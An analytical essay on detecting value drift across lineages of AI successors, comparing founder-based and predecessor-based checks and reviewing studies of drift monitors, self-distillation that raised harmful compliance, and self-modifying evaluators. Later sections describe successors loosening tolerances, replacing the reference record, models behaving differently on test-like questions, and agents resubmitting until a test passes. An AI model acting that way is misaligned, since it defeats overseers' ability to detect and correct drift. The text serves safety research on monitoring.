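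In the running example, a reviewer who compares each agent with the founder is certain to accept a_3, whose measured distance is at most 0.09, and certain to refuse a_7, whose measured distance is at least 0.11. The reviewer could accept or refuse agents a_4 to a_6. Comparing each agent with its predecessor is less reliable, because a true step of 0.02 can produce any reading from 0 to 0.05. To avoid refusing such steps at random, the reviewer would have to raise the limit to 0.05, which would also let through true steps of 0.08.

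The errors accumulate only if the reviewer makes a fresh comparison at each generation and then discards it. Suppose the reviewer instead measures every agent's weight once, to within 0.015, and records it. The signed differences between neighbouring records add up to the latest record minus the first. The errors in the intermediate records cancel, so the total is off by at most 0.03, however long the chain is. But this total is itself a comparison with the founder, which a reviewer who has kept the records can make without measuring anything again.

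### Is the non-transitivity in the values or in the test?

In the running example, everyone measures perfectly, but closeness is still not transitive because the founder tolerates small differences. Imperfect measurement can cause the same failure of transitivity even when the founder tolerates no differences.

Halpern illustrates this with a robot that tastes coffee. Its sensor works in steps of ten grains of sugar, so 0 to 9 grains should give a reading of 0, 10 to 19 grains a reading of 1, and so on. With a perfect sensor, "gives the same reading" would be transitive. Halpern then adds an error of up to four grains, so a cup with n grains can give any reading from ⌊(n − 4)/10⌋ to ⌊(n + 4)/10⌋, where the brackets mean rounding down. Since the same cup can give two neighbouring readings on two tastings, the robot reports two cups as equally sweet if their readings differ by at most one.

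Cups one grain apart always count as equally sweet under this rule. Cups are guaranteed to count as different only if they are at least 28 grains apart, because only then must their readings differ by at least two. Halpern puts this threshold at eighteen grains, but a gap of eighteen guarantees only that the readings differ, and the robot ignores a difference of one. For example, a cup with 16 grains can give a reading of 2 and a cup with 34 grains a reading of 3.

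The correction doesn't affect his argument. If 29 cups are lined up, each with one more grain of sugar than the last, the robot will report that every cup is just as sweet as its neighbour, but that the last cup is sweeter than the first. Its reports of equal sweetness are not transitive, even though the amounts of sugar are ordered and "has the same amount of sugar" is transitive.

A founder that wanted successors with *exactly* its own values would be in the robot's position. Its standard would be transitive, but any workable test would have to allow differences smaller than its measurement error, so the test results would not be transitive. Better instruments would reduce this problem, but they would not help with the running example, where the standard itself allows small differences. Halpern's account therefore explains only the non-transitivity in a chain of successors that comes from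 measurement error.

For both sources, comparing a successor with the founder can reveal drift that every comparison with a predecessor misses. A reviewer who can't detect differences below 0.03 will miss every step in the running example, however many times they check, but can detect the difference of 0.04 between a_2 and the founder.

Halpern also makes the verdict depend on the state of whoever gives it. For example, the robot's sense of sweetness may be dulled after three cups of sweet coffee. He uses this to explain the sorites paradox. He suggests that when people agree that removing one grain from a heap leaves a heap, they imagine someone answering for the first time. That person would very probably still call the pile a heap if it had one grain fewer. Someone who has answered hundreds of times as the pile shrank is in a different state, and must at some point stop calling it a heap.

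He also discusses an observation by Diana Raffman about colour patches that run from red to orange. People who judge two neighbouring patches together will put them in the same category, but they may label one of those patches differently when they see it with its other neighbour. A reviewer who always looks at a successor beside its predecessor is inclined to give both the same verdict. It would be better to show a_12 and the founder's record to someone who has never seen the eleven agents in between.

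### When nobody is watching

*An observer-based approach to the sorites paradox and the logic derived from that* (Tzouvaras, 2026) also uses an observer, but adds time. At each moment the observer either watches an object and gives a verdict on it, or looks elsewhere and gives none. Tzouvaras calls an object "imperceptibly changing" if an observer who watches it at two consecutive moments always gives the same verdict at both.

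So if an observer watches at every moment from t to s, the verdict at t is the same as at t + 1, which is the same as at t + 2, and so on up to s. An observer who says "not bald" at t and "bald" at s must therefore have looked away in between. Tzouvaras points out that we notice a friend has aged when we meet after several years, but we don't notice it in a spouse we see every day.

Tzouvaras's account is doubtful as an explanation of how people behave, because its definition already assumes the tolerance principle for anyone who keeps watching. On Halpern's account, a person who sits through every question will eventually change their answer, even without a gap in observation. Tzouvaras defends the gaps by citing psychologists and vision scientists, who told him that human attention lapses and that the cells in the eye tire. Software does not tire, so an automated reviewer could inspect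 every generation without a break. If it approves whatever is close to the last approved agent, it fits the definition exactly, and its verdict will never change.

A reviewer who compares each agent with the last one inspected would do better to inspect less often. Tzouvaras notes that if sand falls at one grain per millisecond and the observer looks once a second, a thousand grains arrive between looks and the change may become visible. In the running example, a reviewer with a limit of 0.03 passes every agent when inspecting each generation, but finds a difference of 0.04 at the first check when inspecting every second generation.

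If the reviewer compares only every fifth generation with the founder, the four agents between checks pass no test, so their drift has no bound unless something else limits the size of their steps. If no true step exceeds 0.02, the four agents after an accepted one can add at most 0.08, which raises the bound on drift from 0.13 to 0.21. Comparing every generation with the founder spans the longest possible interval and leaves no agent unchecked, so it should be the default unless each check is very resource-intensive.

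### A founder comparison in use

*SAHOO* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor for language models that repeatedly improve their own answers. The monitor measures drift from the initial model rather than the preceding one, so that noisy changes between cycles can't hide a long-term trend.

The Goal Drift Index is a weighted sum of four comparisons between the current answer and the first one, where 0 means no change and higher values mean more drift. The comparisons use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text.

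| Part of the index | What it compares | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic | The directions of the two answers' embeddings | 0.38 |
| Distributional | The spread of recent embeddings and of the original ones | 0.29 |
| Structural | Length, number of lines, code blocks and other layout | 0.21 |
| Lexical | How often each word or word-piece occurs | 0.12 |

People labelled whether each answer in a small set showed substantial drift, and Sahoo and colleagues chose the weights and threshold (0.44) that best matched those labels. They then ran the model Qwen3-8B for up to 20 cycles of improvement on 189 tasks, 63 each in writing code, answering questions truthfully and solving mathematical problems.

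Mean drift was 0.320 for code, 0.354 for truthfulness and 0.330 for mathematics, all below the threshold. But the scores varied widely between tasks. For code, the threshold was exactly one standard deviation (0.120) above the mean. If the scores were normally distributed, about one code task in six would exceed it.

Sahoo and colleagues did not retrain the model in this experiment. Each "improved model" is the same model with a new prompt, so the results concern drift in a series of revised answers, not in a lineage of agents. The paper also reports its convergence rate inconsistently. It says that 173 of the 189 tasks converged, but gives this as 27.5% in one place and 91.5% in another. The correct percentage is 91.5%, but a caption says that 72.5% of tasks did not converge, so the conflict is more than a single misprint.

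A more basic problem is that the index measures change, whether good or bad. Code accuracy rose from 0.672 to 0.795 over the cycles, yet replacing a faulty program with a correct one counts as drift. A low score also doesn't show that a model has stayed truthful, since a separate check on the truthfulness tasks found 91 fabrications even though mean drift stayed below the threshold.

The bound of 2δ doesn't carry over to the index either, because the index's semantic part violates the triangle inequality. That part is (1 − cos θ)/2, where θ is the angle between two embeddings. If an embedding turns by 6° in the same direction at each of twenty steps, each step scores about 0.003 and the twenty scores add up to 0.055, but the total turn of 120° scores 0.75. Squared differences had the same fault. Comparing each successor with its predecessor on this measure would barely detect such drift.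 Comparing with the founder still works, because it gives the 0.75 directly.

### Experiments that retrain over several generations

Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026), in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, retrained their models by self-distillation, in which a model learns to give the same answers without a hint that it would have given with one. The updated model then becomes the teacher for the next round. They used 20 harmful requests, all of which the original models refused or answered safely, and hints that seemed innocent, such as the word "Excellent".

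In the strongest setting, the rate of compliance with harmful requests rose from 31% to 97% for Qwen3 14B and from 26% to 94% for Phi-4 14B. These figures come from a separate benchmark of 440 unsafe questions, so the change had spread well beyond the training requests. They were measured at the training round that scored highest on a validation set, so they show how bad the drift can get rather than where it typically ends. Performance on tasks such as mathematics stayed intact, so a reviewer who tested only ability would have missed the drift.

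The hint made a large difference. "Do not help with my request" left compliance about the same or lowered it. When a simulated user praised the refusals, compliance still rose, to as much as 64%. Harmless requests caused the effect when a special search selected them, but not when they were chosen at random. Abdel Sadek and colleagues hypothesize that the hint slightly shifts the first few words of an answer and that each round amplifies the shift.

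They found that the models diverged further from the initial model as training went on. They did not report the distance between successive models, so we can't tell from the experiment whether comparing each model with its predecessor would have caught the problem. As an illustration, if Qwen3's rise of 66 percentage points were spread evenly over 33 rounds, each round would add two points, which a reviewer could easily mistake for noise.

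A model can be compared with ancestors more than one generation back. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (2026) compares models with their parents, grandparents and great-grandparents, and finds that drift increases with the number of generations. But its method is meant to establish which model descends from which, and it compares the models' knowledge, not their values.

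Successors can drift even if each one is built from a fresh copy of the founder, because the data passed between generations can drift. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) uses this design for ten generations. Each generation starts from the same base model and receives only the text that the previous generation wrote, which isolates the effect of the data.

*Break Step* (2026) compares continuing from the previous model with restarting from the base model (the founder), using one small model, StableLM-2-1.6B. After three generations, the two chains had matching diversity and perplexity (a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a language model). In five of the eight models tested, including those that restarted, slow drift raised perplexity by between 33% and about 100% within three generations. Neither diversity nor perplexity measures values, but the result suggests that starting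 each successor from the founder does not remove the need to compare it with the founder afterwards.

All such comparisons need an estimate of η, which most studies of drift do not provide. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, estimates it by comparing two samples of answers from the same model. Any difference between them is noise, since the true difference is zero. When the method later detects no change in an altered model, Kaplan also reports how large a change it could have missed. With a modest number of questions, the method reliably detects shifts of a few percentage points.

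Kaplan then fine-tuned two models on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. When one of them, Qwen3.5-9B, was allowed to reason before answering, its answers looked like those of a model trained on correct advice until more than three-quarters of the training advice was harmful. With reasoning off, they got steadily worse as the harmful share increased. A founder comparison that used only one setting could have passed a model that had already changed. The shift was also concentrated in a few kinds of behaviour, and an overall score across all the questions missed it. Both findings are reasons to use a distance that takes the largest difference over many conditions instead of the average.

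### The case against the founder as the standard

Comparing each successor with the founder protects the founder's values whether or not those values are good. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that this applies to their own index. If the first model was misaligned, the index measures how far later models have drifted from that misalignment.

Suppose the founder is mistaken and the right weight for the protected interest is 0.60. In the running example, a reviewer who tolerates a difference of 0.10 from the founder stops the lineage after a_5, so it never reaches a_10, which has exactly the right weight. This is a real drawback, but comparing each successor with its predecessor would not fix the founder's mistake. The lineage would then pass through 0.60 and continue to 0.40 at a_20, which is as far below the right weight as the founder was above it.

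The triangle inequality also limits how far a mistaken founder can put later agents from the right values. If the founder is 0.20 from the right values and every agent is within 0.10 of the founder, then every agent is within 0.30 of the right values, however long the chain. If each agent is instead compared with its predecessor, the bound at generation n is 0.20 + 0.02n. The founder's error adds the same 0.20 to both bounds, but the second also grows with each generation and reaches 0.60 at generation 20.

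The objection is stronger if something pulls the lineage towards better values. Suppose later agents learn more about the protected interest and adjust its weight in small steps until it settles at 0.60. Predecessor comparisons would allow all of this change, but a founder comparison would block half of it. The choice therefore depends partly on why values change. A fixed standard holds the lineage back if the cause is better evidence or reasoning, but it stops harmful drift if the cause is a flaw in training or a competitive advantage for agents that care less about the interest. The distance from the founder is the same in both cases, so it can't be used to distinguish them.

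A founder may also have no view on the choices that later agents face, so comparing them with the founder is least useful where they most need guidance. For example, a hospital founded to treat smallpox has to decide what to do once the disease is gone, and its charter may not help. Two successors could agree with the founder on every outcome it could describe and disagree completely with each other about the new ones. Their distance from the founder is zero when measured on the old outcomes but undefined when measured on all outcomes.

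Finally, the founder might have changed its mind if it had thought for longer. People often regard such changes in themselves as improvements, and it seems perverse to hold a successor to a view that its founder would have given up. One could use the founder's values *after reflection* as the standard, but somebody has to work out what those are. If a_12, whose weight is 0.56, does this, it may sincerely conclude that the founder would have ended up at about 0.56. It would be better to keep a copy of the founder and ask it, although a much more capable successor might be able to persuade the copy of almost anything.

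These objections show that a founder might reasonably want its standard to change, but not that each successor should be free to change it.

### When the successor can change the test

The bound of δ + η assumes that the record of the founder's values, the distance measure and the tolerance δ all stay fixed. If each successor raises the tolerance by 0.02, then at generation n the tolerance is 0.10 + 0.02n and the drift in the running example is 0.02n, so every agent passes by the same margin of 0.10 until the weight reaches zero. If each accepted agent instead replaces the founder in the record, the test becomes a predecessor comparison with a limit of 0.10 per step, even though the reviewer still calls it a founder comparison.

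Changes to the measurement are harder to notice. If the latest agent judges the next one, its judgement may drift along with its values. If the error starts at 0.03 and grows by 0.01 per generation, the bound at generation 20 is 0.33 instead of 0.13, even though nobody has changed the tolerance or the record.

In *Deconstructing Superintelligence*, Perrier (2026) studies systems that can modify their own evaluators, including the tests by which they recognise themselves. Perrier treats updating a system, telling its features apart and describing it as three operations, and asks whether their order matters. If an update changes the tests on which the system's description of itself depends, updating the system and then describing it generally gives a different result from describing it and then updating the description, though the differences can happen to cancel. A successor that reports "I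 still care about the protected interest" may be using a test for caring that its predecessor would not have recognised.

On this analysis, a self-modifying system can fully control its own modification only if its updates can change whatever structure identifies it over time, and then nothing guarantees that this structure will stay the same. Perrier mentions the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is an improvement. Anyone who built one would have to supply an endless series of evaluators, each checking the one below, or declare one of them fixed.

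Perrier's argument is algebraic and includes no experiment or bound on drift. The failure of two operations to commute doesn't by itself mean that values have become worse. But the argument adds to the arithmetic a reason to doubt that a system could restore the lost guarantee by testing itself more carefully, since the more careful test would also be open to revision.

### A fixed test and a budget for revisions

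The obvious remedy is for someone outside the chain to hold the founder's record, the tolerance, the questions, the model settings and the judge, so that no successor can alter them. The judge need not be perfect. Kaplan argues that an AI judge's biases cancel out if they are the same when it rates a model before and after a change, unless the change falls entirely within its blind spots. This is a good reason to rerun any upgraded judge on the founder before using it on later successors.

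A fixed test also has weaknesses. Kaplan warns that a model which behaves differently on questions that look like a test can defeat any behavioural measurement, and Sahoo and colleagues say the same of a system designed to evade their index. Even an honest agent can exploit the error η by accident. If it keeps submitting new candidates until one passes, those that pass will tend to be ones whose drift the test underestimated. The bound of 0.13 still holds, but more of the accepted agents will have drift close to it.

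Fixing the test also fixes the founder's mistakes. A compromise is to let people outside the chain approve revisions to the standard, with a limit on how much they may change it. Suppose each revision moves the standard by at most ρ and there can be at most K revisions. By the triangle inequality, every agent that passes is within

δ + η + Kρ

of the original founder. With five revisions of 0.02 each, the bound is 0.23 at any length of chain.

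The limit on the number of revisions is essential because without it the reviewers face a second sorites, in which each new standard is close enough to the last but the standards themselves drift without end. Spacing the revisions out only slows the drift. One revision of 0.02 every ten generations still adds 0.20 after a hundred.

A simpler rule lets the reviewers revise the standard as often as they like, provided that it stays within a distance B of the founder's original values. Every agent that passes is then within B + δ + η of the founder. This rule is also a founder comparison, but of standards instead of agents. One advantage is that the reviewers can reverse a mistaken revision without using up any of the permitted distance.

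The budget could cover decisions about outcomes that the founder never considered, as well as changes in weight, if the reviewers can agree on how much of the budget each decision uses. They would find it hard to avoid some arbitrariness, because the founder had no view on those outcomes to measure from.

Someone could also raise B. As with the Gödel machine, the series of safeguards has to stop at a rule that people decide to leave alone. The mathematics doesn't determine which rule that is, but it does show what each budget B allows. A founder that is sure of its values can set B to zero. If it suspects that its weight of 0.80 might be too high by 0.20, it needs a B of at least 0.10, so that reviewers could move the standard to 0.70 and accept an agent at 0.60. The same budget would also let them approve that agent if 0.80 had been right.
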